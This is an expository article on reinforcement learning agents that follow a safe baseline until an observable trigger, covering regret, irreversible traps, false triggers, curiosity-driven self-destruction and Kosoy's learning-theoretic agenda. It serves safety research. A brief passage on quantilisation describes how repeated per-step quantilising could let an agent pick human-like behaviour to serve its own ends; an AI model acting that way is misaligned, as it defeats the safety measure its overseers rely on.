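# Reinforcement learning agents that follow a safe baseline policy until an observable trigger

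## Policies, regret and mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. To find out which actions lead to high rewards, the agent has to try things it has not tried before. This does little harm in a video game, where a mistake means losing a few seconds of play, but a controller experimenting with a real helicopter can cause a crash that cannot be undone. One family of designs for such settings keeps the agent on a default policy that its designers believe to be safe until some observable event occurs, and only then lets the agent follow the policy it prefers.

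### The agent and its environment

At each time step, the agent takes an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) define policies and environments as functions of the history. A policy π takes the history and returns probabilities for the next action. An environment μ takes the history and the action just chosen, and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. Together, π and μ determine the probability of every possible future, and therefore the expected reward of π in μ. The agent does not know μ, but at best knows a class of environments that includes it.

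Most of the theory is about a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities and a reward function R. The agent sees the current state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A chess position is roughly a state, but a single photograph of a moving car is not, because it leaves out the speed. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can act optimally from the current state alone, but one that doesn't know them still needs the history, which contains all its evidence about them.

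### Value and Q-value

Rewards arrive over an endless future, and a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes their sum finite: a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the discounted sum by (1 − γ) therefore turns it into a weighted average, and that average is the value of the policy:

V(π, μ) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

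Values then lie between 0 and 1, and a policy that earns 0.3 at every step has value 0.3 for any γ. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999, so it grows without bound as γ approaches 1. V*(μ) is the highest value that any policy attains in μ, and in an MDP, V*(s) is the highest value attainable from state s onwards.

The Q-value of an action is the value of taking that action now and acting optimally ever after:

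Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · R(s, a) + γ · E[V*(s′)]

Here s′ is the state the action leads to. The immediate reward is multiplied by (1 − γ), so when γ is close to 1, the reward of a single step has little effect on the Q-value, which depends almost entirely on s′.

### Regret and learnability

Regret compares the agent with a policy that knew the environment from the start:

Reg(π, μ) = V*(μ) − V(π, μ)

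An agent that does not know its environment will incur some regret, but this regret may vanish as the horizon grows. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to 0 as γ approaches 1 in every environment of the class. The optimal policy for any single environment has zero regret there, but the learner must do well in all of them without knowing which one it is in. Leike and colleagues state the same idea without discounting. They count a class as learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret, meaning that the total reward lost over T steps grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step goes to 0.

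The class of environments consisting of two slot machines with unknown payout rates is learnable. Suppose the agent spends its first 100 steps trying both machines and, in the worst case, earns nothing. Losing the first k steps' reward lowers value by at most 1 − γᵏ. For k = 100, this is 0.63 at γ = 0.99, 0.095 at γ = 0.999 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. The agent may still settle on the worse machine by bad luck, but it can make that unlikely by slowly lengthening the trial as γ rises. Experimenting does little harm here because it doesn't reduce the rewards available afterward.

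### Why ordinary guarantees need recoverable mistakes

The same reasoning underlies the guarantees for MDPs, and there the assumption behind it becomes visible. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an algorithm, UCRL2, that follows a principle of optimism. It keeps the set of all MDPs that fit the observations so far, picks the most favourable of them, and follows a policy that is nearly optimal for that one. If the optimism was mistaken, disappointing data correct it. With S states and A actions, the reward lost over T undiscounted steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

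34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

The important quantity in the bound is D, the diameter of the MDP. It is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the pair of states where that number is largest. Jaksch and colleagues explain that D appears because an exploring learner may wander into a bad part of the MDP and need up to D steps to get back to a good one. They also showed that some dependence on D is unavoidable. For any learning algorithm, there is an MDP of diameter D on which the expected loss is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided the other quantities are large enough. If some state has no way back, D is infinite and the upper bound gives no guarantee.

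An MDP with a finite diameter is called "communicating". Many writers call this property "ergodic", but Jaksch and colleagues reserve that word for the stronger condition that every policy eventually visits every state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, state the assumption informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that papers present it as a harmless technicality although most physical systems violate it, and give the example of a robot helicopter that cannot recover by itself after a crash. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, also say that much of the field assumes the problem away.

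The assumption is still in use. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, tighten the bounds considerably, and they also note that without resets an average-reward guarantee needs some structural condition, such as a communicating MDP. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives as a sufficient condition that every state be escapable, meaning that from it the agent can still reach the states among which the optimal policy eventually moves. An absorbing "fatal state", which the agent can enter but never leave, violates this condition.

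### Heaven and Hell

No better algorithm could overcome this limit, as a very small example proves. Marcus Hutter posed the example in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and later named it HeavenHell in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

There are two environments, μ₁ and μ₀, and two actions, 1 and 0. Only the first action affects the rewards. In μ₁, action 1 leads to Heaven, where every reward from then on is 1, and action 0 leads to Hell, where every reward is 0. In μ₀, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Both environments are deterministic MDPs, and an agent that knows which one it is in can get value 1 with a trivial policy.

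Before its first action, any learner has an empty history, so it cannot tell μ₁ from μ₀ and must choose action 1 with the same probability p in both.

| | Value if the first action is 1 | Value if the first action is 0 | Expected value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In μ₁ | 1 | 0 | p | 1 − p |
| In μ₀ | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | p |

The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more for every p and every γ, and the class is not learnable. Tossing a coin gives a regret of exactly 1/2 in each environment, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret. This result holds regardless of the learner's memory or computing power. The learner can identify its environment from the first reward, but too late to reduce its regret.

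Beliefs about which environment is more likely can reduce the learner's expected regret but not eliminate it. A learner that gives μ₁ a probability of 0.9 will choose action 1 and expect a regret of 0.1, however long the future is. With the slot machines, by contrast, a long enough future made the loss from learning arbitrarily small.

The difference between the two cases is a trap. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes a trap as a state that, once reached, forces total regret to grow in proportion to time. In terms of Q-values, an action enters a trap if its Q-value stays below that of the best available action in the limit as γ approaches 1. A detour of 100 steps is not a trap by this definition, since the value it loses, at most 1 − γ¹⁰⁰, vanishes in the limit. But an agent with a fixed γ of 0.99 can lose 63% of the maximum possible value to the same detour, so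 in practice the difference between a trap and a serious mistake is a matter of degree.

Regret remains a problem even if the agent is not forced to gamble at once. Suppose the agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and a risky action that it may take at any time, or never. In one environment the risky action leads permanently to Heaven, in the other to Hell. As long as the agent plays safe, the two environments produce identical histories, so the time τ at which it first takes the risk has the same distribution in both. Let g be the expected value of γ^τ, counting it as 0 if the agent never takes the risk. The regret is then (1 − g)/2 in the Heaven environment and g/2 in the Hell environment. These add up to 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4, however long the agent waits. An agent that always plays safe never suffers a disaster, but its regret is 1/2 in the Heaven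 environment.

### Resets and kinder yardsticks

Besides assuming that traps do not exist, theorists commonly use two methods to get guarantees despite such examples. One is to divide time into episodes and return the agent to the starting state after each, which suits any task that can be practised in a simulator. Kosoy objects that this method fails for a spacecraft or a surgical operation if the simulation leaves out important physical details.

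The other approach is to redefine regret. Zamir and colleagues give bounds for γ-regret, which adds up V*(sₜ) − rₜ over the states sₜ that the agent visits. Because this compares the agent with the best anyone could do from its current state, the bounds are sublinear without any assumption about recoverability. In HeavenHell, a learner that goes to Hell at the first step loses 1 at that step and nothing afterwards, because the best attainable value in Hell is 0. Its γ-regret over T steps is therefore 1, while its ordinary regret, measured against a policy that went to Heaven, is T.

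Hutter similarly proposed, in both works, counting the fatal choice as one wrong decision. He called this fairer because the agent had too little information to choose well. That seems right as a measure of how well an agent learns. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, then draws again. Leike and colleagues could prove that this approaches optimal value in every environment of a countable class, including those with traps, because they similarly measure the optimum from the agent's own history. To bound ordinary regret, they had to add a recoverability assumption, which they call unavoidable.

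But the more lenient measure is the wrong one for deciding whether to switch a machine on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that this measure counts an agent in Hell as a success. Kosoy adds that algorithms built to do well by such measures on broad classes of environments tend to explore at random, and so enter every trap they encounter.

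If traps are possible and the agent gets only one attempt, it needs the missing information before it takes the irreversible step. Plaut and colleagues sort the remaining approaches into those that give the agent knowledge in advance and those that give it someone to ask. Neither approach has a long history. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) found very little theory for agents that face irreversible actions and have a single attempt.

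Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice helicopter pilot who lifts the helicopter barely off the ground and puts it down again. Until the pilot is more skilled, they stay low enough that shutting the helicopter down would still land it safely. An agent with a switching policy similarly acts safely at first, then changes policy when something it can observe makes the change reasonable.

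## How a switching policy is defined and what it is worth

A switching policy follows a safe baseline policy β until an event called the trigger, then switches to the preferred policy π. Let hₜ be the history just before the agent chooses its action aₜ, and let τ be the time of the trigger, with τ = ∞ if the trigger never occurs. Then β chooses every action before time τ, and π chooses the action at time τ and all later ones.

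### What can serve as a trigger

The time τ has to be a stopping time, which means that for every t, the history hₜ determines whether the trigger has occurred by time t. Examples are step 500, the first step at which a thermometer reads above 80 degrees, the first step at which an operator has pressed a button, and whichever of these comes first. The last step before a crash is not a stopping time, because nobody can identify it until the crash has happened.

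The definition also excludes events that do not appear in the history, such as a hairline crack in a rotor blade that no sensor detects. For the same reason, it usually excludes the moment at which π becomes safe. A designer would like to switch at that moment, but whether π is safe depends on the unknown environment. The designer therefore has to use an observable event that is good evidence of safety, such as a passed test or a long run of accurate predictions. Sometimes that event will occur when π is not safe, which is called a false trigger.

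Whether a trigger is observable depends on who is observing. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, study drones on which a remote pilot or an onboard collision-avoidance system can temporarily override the navigation policy. They define a joint history for the policy and its supervisors, each of which uses only the part available to it. The collision-avoidance system may detect an aircraft that is missing from the navigation policy's data. The navigation policy then cannot anticipate the override, but the time of the override is still a stopping time with respect to the joint history, which is sufficient for the mathematics.

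Triggers may also involve chance. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines an operator that turns any policy into an interruptible one. At each step, the agent follows an interruption policy with some probability and its original policy otherwise. If the history includes the result of each random draw, the first interruption is also a stopping time.

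### One policy over histories

The switching policy σ gives the probability of each action a after each history h:

σ(a | h) = β(a | h) if the trigger has not occurred in h, and π(a | h) if it has

This is an ordinary policy because it gives action probabilities for every history. The switching time τ must be a stopping time, since otherwise the agent would need to know the future to decide which line of the rule applies.

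The definitions of value and regret therefore apply to σ without any new theory, as do the limits on what a learner can achieve. The value of σ cannot exceed V*(μ) in any environment μ. In HeavenHell, every trigger comes too late, because β has to choose the first action, which can be fatal. A switching policy can help only if the agent can act safely while it waits and useful evidence arrives during that time.

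Even in a known MDP, a switching policy needs more than the current state. A robot may pass through the same doorway before and after the trigger, and it should follow β the first time and π the second. The agent can tell the two occasions apart with one bit of memory, b, which is 0 before the trigger and 1 from then on. If β and π depend only on the state s, σ depends only on the pair (s, b). The trigger may require additional memory. If it fires after ten successful landings, the agent also has to count successful landings until the tenth.

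*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended the notion of an action to include options. An option is a policy with a rule for where it may start and a condition for when it ends. A switching policy is a simple case with two options in a row: β, which ends at the trigger, and π, which never ends. Sutton, Singh and colleagues call the resulting rule for individual actions a "flat policy". Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, notes in lecture slides that a flat policy usually depends on more than the current state, because the action depends on which option is running.

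### The reverse order

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) defines a "switched policy" in which the trusted policy comes second. An agent trained to imitate an expert acts first and can hand over to the expert when its training no longer determines what it should do. An episode has H steps, numbered from 1. The stopping time τ depends on the states and actions up to the current state, before the agent chooses its next action, and τ = H + 1 means that the agent never hands over. The switched policy follows the learned policy on steps 1 to τ − 1 and the expert from step τ onwards.

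The definition matches that of σ with the roles exchanged, but timing errors have opposite effects. In the arrangement of Goel and colleagues, a trigger that comes too early makes the expert take over unnecessarily, which wastes little besides the expert's time, while one that comes too late is dangerous. With a safe baseline, a late trigger loses some reward, and an early one may hand control to an unsafe policy.

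Goel and colleagues measure the switched policy by comparing its expected cost over the whole episode with the expert's. They also consider a narrower measure that counts only the costs before τ. If the agent hands over a car in the middle of a skid, only the full measure includes the crash that follows.

The analysis relies on a property of stopping times that holds whichever policy runs first. Given the history up to τ, the rest of the run has the same probabilities as if the second policy had been in charge from the start, so the first policy affects later events only through that history. The periods before and after τ can therefore be analysed separately, both for the risk of catastrophe and for the loss of reward.

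### The chance of a catastrophe

If a catastrophe happens at all, it happens either before the trigger or afterwards. Therefore:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe before τ) + P(τ < ∞ and catastrophe from τ onwards)

The two sides are equal unless a single run can contain catastrophes in both periods, in which case the right-hand side counts that run twice.

The probability of a catastrophe before τ depends on β and the trigger, since π has not yet acted. It cannot be higher than the probability that β would ever cause a catastrophe if it ran forever. The other probability is an average over the histories at which the trigger fires:

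P(τ < ∞ and catastrophe from τ onwards) = E[1{τ < ∞} · P_π(catastrophe from τ onwards | h_τ)]

Here 1{τ < ∞} is 1 if the trigger fires and 0 if it does not. This average is small if π is safe after the histories at which the trigger tends to fire. π's behaviour anywhere else does not affect the average. This is the main attraction of the design, because it is much easier to show that a policy is safe in some recognisable circumstances than in all of them.

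Suppose β has a 0.5% chance of ever causing a catastrophe, there is a 1% chance that a false trigger ever occurs, and π has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe after a genuine trigger. Even if every false trigger leads to a catastrophe, the total chance of a catastrophe is at most 1.7%. Each of the three chances has to cover the whole run, however long it lasts.

The baseline β may cause some of the risk after the trigger. For example, if β keeps a helicopter hovering until its battery is nearly empty, no crash occurs before the trigger, but π then starts with a helicopter that may not reach a landing site.

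### The cost of waiting

While the agent follows β, it usually earns less than it could. If π is optimal from τ onwards, the total loss compared with the optimum is

V*(h₀) − V(σ) = E[ Σ γᵗ · (V*(hₜ) − Q*(hₜ, aₜ)) ], where the sum runs over all t < τ

Here V* and Q* depend on the history instead of the state. The difference V* − Q* is the expected return lost by taking the baseline's action aₜ instead of an optimal one. It is never negative, and it is zero whenever β takes an optimal action.

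To derive the formula, recall that Q*(hₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of (1 − γ)rₜ + γV*(hₜ₊₁). In expectation, the term for time t is therefore equal to

γᵗV*(hₜ) − γᵗ⁺¹V*(hₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)γᵗrₜ

In the sum over all t before τ, every V* term except the first and last cancels, leaving V*(h₀) minus γ^τ · V*(h_τ) minus the discounted rewards earned before τ. The subtracted terms are the value of acting optimally from the trigger onwards and the value β collects until then, so their expected sum is the value of σ. The derivation requires τ to be a stopping time, because hₜ then determines whether t < τ, and the outcome of aₜ cannot affect whether the sum includes the term for time t.

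This is a special case of the performance difference lemma, for which *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first references. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the lemma by the same cancellation without assuming that either policy is optimal, which is useful here because a real agent's preferred policy rarely is. If we replace V* and Q* with the value functions of π, the sum measures how much worse σ is than following π from the start. Some terms can then be negative because β may choose better actions than π would have, so waiting may be beneficial.

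When γ is close to 1, a step at which β merely earns less than it could lowers the total value very little, but a step that destroys a later opportunity can remove a large part of it. The baseline that loses the least value is therefore one that preserves later opportunities, even if it earns almost nothing.

The assumption that π is optimal from τ onwards is strong, because π has to continue from a history that another policy produced. Conrad and colleagues tested this in simulated drone flights. Their navigation policy was a recurrent neural network, which compresses the history into an internal memory. During an override, that memory also recorded the results of manoeuvres the network had not chosen. After the network regained control, the risk of collision was higher than without an interruption. Three redesigned networks received information about the interruption, and the best of them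 had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard network. A switching policy with a safe baseline has the same weakness if π learned only from its own behaviour.

### When to switch

Choosing τ is an optimal stopping problem. At every history before the trigger, the agent can either switch now or follow β for at least one more step. Let W(h) be the highest value attainable from h by any choice of switching time, and let V_π(h) be the value of following π from h. Then

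W(h) = max{ V_π(h), E[(1 − γ)r + γW(h′)] }

where r is the next reward under β and h′ is the history one step later. The agent should switch as soon as V_π(h) is at least as large as the value of continuing.

*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) proves a result of this form for deciding when to end a series of experiments. If the rule for designing the experiments is fixed, the best stopping decision is deterministic and is found by comparing the reward for stopping with the value of continuing. On a simple benchmark, an agent that instead treated stopping as one more action, chosen at random with learned probabilities, did not reliably find the right behaviour and received less reward than one that used this comparison.

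If the agent is uncertain about its environment, the value of continuing includes the value of what it may learn. In the standard version of the problem, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the agent does not know the true state, updates its belief by Bayes' formula after each observation, and then stops or continues. Dynamic programming gives the optimal rule. Each further observation carries a penalty, so the agent is certain to stop eventually. With a safe baseline, however, the optimal τ can be infinite, because the baseline may remain the best available policy forever.

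An agent that can compute these values has little need for a trigger fixed in advance. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) describes a 1999 result by Sutton and colleagues, that interrupting an option whenever another seems better can improve a policy, and proves a version of it for average reward. A switching policy would then leave β before the trigger whenever V_π(h) exceeds the value of continuing. But the theorem assumes the values are correct, and designers usually include a trigger because they don't trust the agent's estimate of V_π. Under this rule, an agent that greatly overestimates V_π will switch at the first step. Fixing the trigger beforehand gives up some reward when the estimate is right in exchange for protection when it is wrong.

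### An example with a green light

Suppose the agent is in one of two equally likely worlds. It can wait, which earns a reward of 0.4 per step, or go, which is irreversible. Going earns 1 per step forever in the good world and 0 in the bad one. While the agent waits in the good world, a green light comes on with probability 0.1 per step and then stays on. In the bad world, the light never comes on. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

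Let G be the value of waiting for the light in the good world. One step of waiting earns 0.4, and after it the light is on with probability 0.1, in which case going has value 1. Hence

G = 0.01 · 0.4 + 0.99 · (0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · G)

which gives G = 0.103/0.109, or about 0.945. In the bad world, an agent that waits for the light waits forever and has value 0.4.

| Policy | Good world | Bad world | Average |
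|---|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wait forever | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Go after 50 steps, whatever happens | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Go when the light comes on | 0.945 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

Waiting 50 steps and then going regardless of the light is worse than going immediately. Waiting helps here only if the agent uses what it observes in the meantime.

The formula for the value lost by waiting gives the same result. In the good world, V* is 1 and the Q-value of waiting one step is 0.01 · 0.4 + 0.99 · 1 = 0.994, so each step of waiting loses 0.006. The expected discounted number of steps until the light comes on is about 9.2, so the total loss is 0.055, the difference between 1 and 0.945. In the bad world, waiting is optimal, so it loses nothing.

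This regret approaches 0 as the horizon grows. In the good world it equals 0.6(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.9γ), which is about 0.006 at γ = 0.999, and in the bad world it is always 0. The two worlds therefore form a learnable class, even though going is a trap in the bad world. Without the light, no policy could keep its regret below 0.24 in both worlds, for any γ.

Waiting for the light is also the optimal choice of τ. If the agent assigns probability p to being in the good world, going at once is worth p and waiting for the light is worth about 0.4 + 0.545p, so going at once is better only if p is above 0.88. But p starts at 0.5 and falls with every step without a light, to 0.26 after 10 steps and 0.11 after 20, so going without the light is never better.

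### How false triggers accumulate

Now suppose the light can come on by mistake in the bad world, with probability 0.001 per step, a hundredth of the probability in the good world. An agent that goes whenever the light comes on now has a value of about 0.364 in the bad world instead of 0.4. Its average over the two worlds falls only slightly, from 0.67 to about 0.65.

By contrast, the chance of catastrophe in the bad world approaches 1 as the agent keeps running, even though the baseline never causes a catastrophe and the trigger is 99.9% reliable at each step. The probability that the light has come on by mistake within n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 10% after 100 steps, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000.

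Discounting hides this in the average value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 700 steps ahead counts less than a thousandth as much as a reward now, and about half of the false triggers come later than that. They affect the average value more when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.999 the average value of going at the light is 0.60, and at γ = 0.9999 it is 0.52, barely more than the value of going at once.

The average also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. In the example so far, going in the bad world earns 0 per step, only 0.4 less than waiting. If it earned less than about −5.6 per step, waiting forever would be better than going whenever the light comes on, even at γ = 0.99.

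A per-step error rate therefore does not guarantee safety. Statisticians make the same distinction when designing alarms for data streams. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, lists three ways to limit false alarms: set a minimum average time until one occurs, cap the probability of one within a given period, or cap the probability that one ever occurs. Independent tests with a constant chance of error can meet any minimum average time, but they are certain to give a false alarm eventually. In the bad world, the average time until a false trigger is 1,000 steps, which may falsely reassure an operator who does not know how long the agent will run.

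*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) points out that a procedure with a long average time to a false alarm can still have a substantial chance of an early one, if it runs for long enough the rest of the time. For example, a monitor that fires falsely at step 1 in half of all runs and at step 1,999 in the other half has an average time to a false alarm of 1,000 steps.

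A safety requirement has to cover the whole run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, includes the constraint that the agent must stay within a set of safe states over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 1% and the horizon is 1,000 steps, the probability that an unreliable light comes on by mistake must be at most about 1 in 100,000 per step. For an unlimited run, no constant error rate above zero is low enough. This holds even if the errors are not independent, as long as the chance of a false trigger at each step, given that none has occurred yet, stays above some fixed positive number. A sensor with a permanent fault that either shows at once or never shows would not accumulate errors in this way.

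The optimal stopping rule for the unreliable light reduces the danger considerably because it depends on when the light comes on. If the light comes on at the first step, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the good world. But a genuine light usually comes on early, so these odds fall by about a tenth with each further step of darkness. From the 50th step on, the good world has a probability below 0.4 even if the light comes on, and the agent does better to ignore it. With this deadline, the average value rises slightly, from 0.654 to 0.664, and the total chance of catastrophe in the bad world is 4.8%, however long the agent runs.

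If going in the bad world earns −5.6 per step, the best deadline is shorter. An agent that responds to the light only during the first 23 steps has a value of about 0.59, whereas one that always responds does no better than waiting forever. A deadline works well here because evidence of the good world appears quickly. Where good evidence may arrive late, the trigger has to remain active. The total error then stays bounded only if tests that start later have ever smaller chances of a false alarm, as in one scheme that Song describes.

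## What makes a baseline policy safe

In the green-light example, we assumed that waiting was safe. Designers of a real agent need grounds for believing that their baseline is safe, and good baselines are hard to find. The most thorough learners cannot be relied on to discover what is dangerous before they do harm, so letting them explore without a baseline would be easier but unsafe.

### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

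*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* studies agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. The value of such an agent's policy must approach, with probability 1, the best value attainable from the agent's history, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. As with the more lenient measures of regret, what the agent has already lost does not count against it.

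The main theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's value does not keep returning arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as those rewards do not fill nearly its whole horizon. Under this assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some ε > 0.

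If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent must either be destroyed or run out of opportunities to be destroyed. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation, arguing that an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities. They admit that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had such means.

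The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose a robot regularly passes the edge of a cliff but drives forward there only twice in its whole existence. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the robot drives forward a third time, and from then on give a reward of 1 forever. A program can calculate this environment too, so the guarantee must hold there. But the robot never makes the third attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second one, the best attainable value is 1 every time the robot passes the cliff, while the robot's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin because of No Heaven, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts, and an induction extends it from single actions to longer manoeuvres.

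The robot therefore drives forward infinitely often. If each attempt destroys it with probability at least ε, it survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500.

A second theorem gives nearly the same result for agents that become optimal only on average over time, such as the Thompson sampling agent of Leike and colleagues. The known algorithms of both types explore so much that the outcome is the same even without the No Heaven assumption.

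The result depends heavily on the words "every environment", because the proof uses a bizarre world in which the third drive off a cliff leads to Heaven. A sensible designer might exclude such worlds. A reader objected in the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that somebody who knows the laws of physics will not change tomorrow has no need to explore so exhaustively. One of the paper's authors replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that an agent with more realistic uncertainty must still choose between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. The reply is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem does show that an agent needs some prior reason to leave certain things untried, and a baseline policy can supply that reason.

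### Why Bayes-optimality is not enough

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a probability for each possible environment and maximises its expected reward under those beliefs. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI does this for all computable environments. The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. It may stop exploring once it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain.

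Cohen, Catt and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always earns 1/2. Action 1 earns 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always earning 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

At step 0, there is a 1/4 chance that action 1 already gives reward. Trying it once, and returning to action 0 if it fails, has an expected value of 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.45 = 0.5875, which is better than the 0.5 from never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives reward is 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most (102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent does better never to try it again. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 200, the agent will get half the available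 reward forever.

Here the agent's caution comes entirely from its prior, and other priors make a Bayes-optimal agent reckless. In the green-light example, going at once is Bayes-optimal for an agent that is confident enough of being in the good world. Vanessa Kosoy describes the opposite failure, "Bayesian paranoia", in which an agent that thinks lifting its left arm could plausibly lead to Hell never lifts the arm, and so never finds out otherwise. The *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* discussion notes that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal therefore tells us almost nothing about its safety unless we also know its prior.

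Computation is also an obstacle. According to Kosoy, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard when traps are possible, even for a modest number of states, actions and hypotheses, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

### Bootstrapping from a baseline

Since 2018, Kosoy's research agenda has aimed for agents with provable regret bounds. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 status report, describes new results and directions, though the overall spirit is similar. Traps prevent any regret bound from covering all computable environments, because both HeavenHell environments are computable.

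Kosoy's response depends on what the bound is for. To certify safety, Kosoy would accept a subjective bound, which holds on average over the agent's own beliefs. But a bound might also explain why intelligent agents succeed in the actual world, not just on average over possible worlds. For this purpose Kosoy proposes "bootstrapping from a safe baseline policy". The baseline thus entered the agenda mainly to explain success rather than to certify safety.

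A subjective bound is a weak guarantee of safety, as another of Kosoy's observations shows. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which of the two HeavenHell actions leads to Heaven. There is then only one environment, and both actions have value 1/2 in it, so neither counts as a trap and any choice has zero regret. Yet the agent still goes to Hell half the time, just as it did when it was uncertain which of two environments it was in.

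The source of the baseline differs from case to case. An individual human gets a baseline from what other people have learned. Civilisation gets part of its baseline from inborn instincts. Kosoy also points to physics for both civilisation and evolution, since effects tend to stay local and dissipate, which makes random actions unlikely to do irreversible damage to the whole world. For an AI aligned with human interests, Kosoy suggests combining imitation learning, in which the agent learns to copy human behaviour, with quantilisation.

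A quantiliser samples from the best fraction q of the baseline's possible actions instead of taking the best one. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline. If the baseline causes a catastrophe with probability one in a million and q is 1%, the quantiliser causes one with probability at most one in 10,000.

This holds if the agent quantilises once, over whole courses of action. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* warns that quantilising a human imitation is safe only when the optimisation is slight, and that repeating it at each step can produce an agent that picks human-like behaviours to serve its own ends. Choosing from the better half of the options at most doubles the probability of any one option, but doing so at each of 20 steps can multiply the probability of a course of action by 2²⁰, about a million.

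What guarantee should the agent have relative to its baseline β? Kosoy's agenda includes a general scheme from which one answer follows. It scores a policy σ by its worst case over all environments μ:

score(σ) = min over μ of [V(σ, μ) + 1 − V(β, μ)]

A score of 1 means that σ does at least as well as β in every environment. This is always possible, even when traps exist, because β itself scores 1. The hard part is doing better than β in some environment without doing worse in another. A score of 1 also doesn't rule out harm, since σ may still go to Hell in environments where β does.

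To let the agent improve on the baseline, Kosoy proposes limiting how far it may deviate from β, with the limit depending on how often β is assumed to fall into traps. Kosoy expects this to yield a regret bound but does not prove one in the agenda. In a related design, Cohen, Catt and Hutter let a trusted mentor do the exploring and prove that their agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

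### Learning about a trap before reaching it

A baseline gives the agent time, which helps only if the agent learns about a trap before it has to face it. Kosoy and a critic argued about this under the agenda. Kosoy first suggested that humanity has avoided traps mainly by living in a favourable environment, where one person or a small group can hardly lead everyone into a trap and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. The critic answered that people avoid traps by thinking, as they did when they phased out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and when they avoided nuclear war. Kosoy replied that governments acted on CFCs only after some damage had become apparent.

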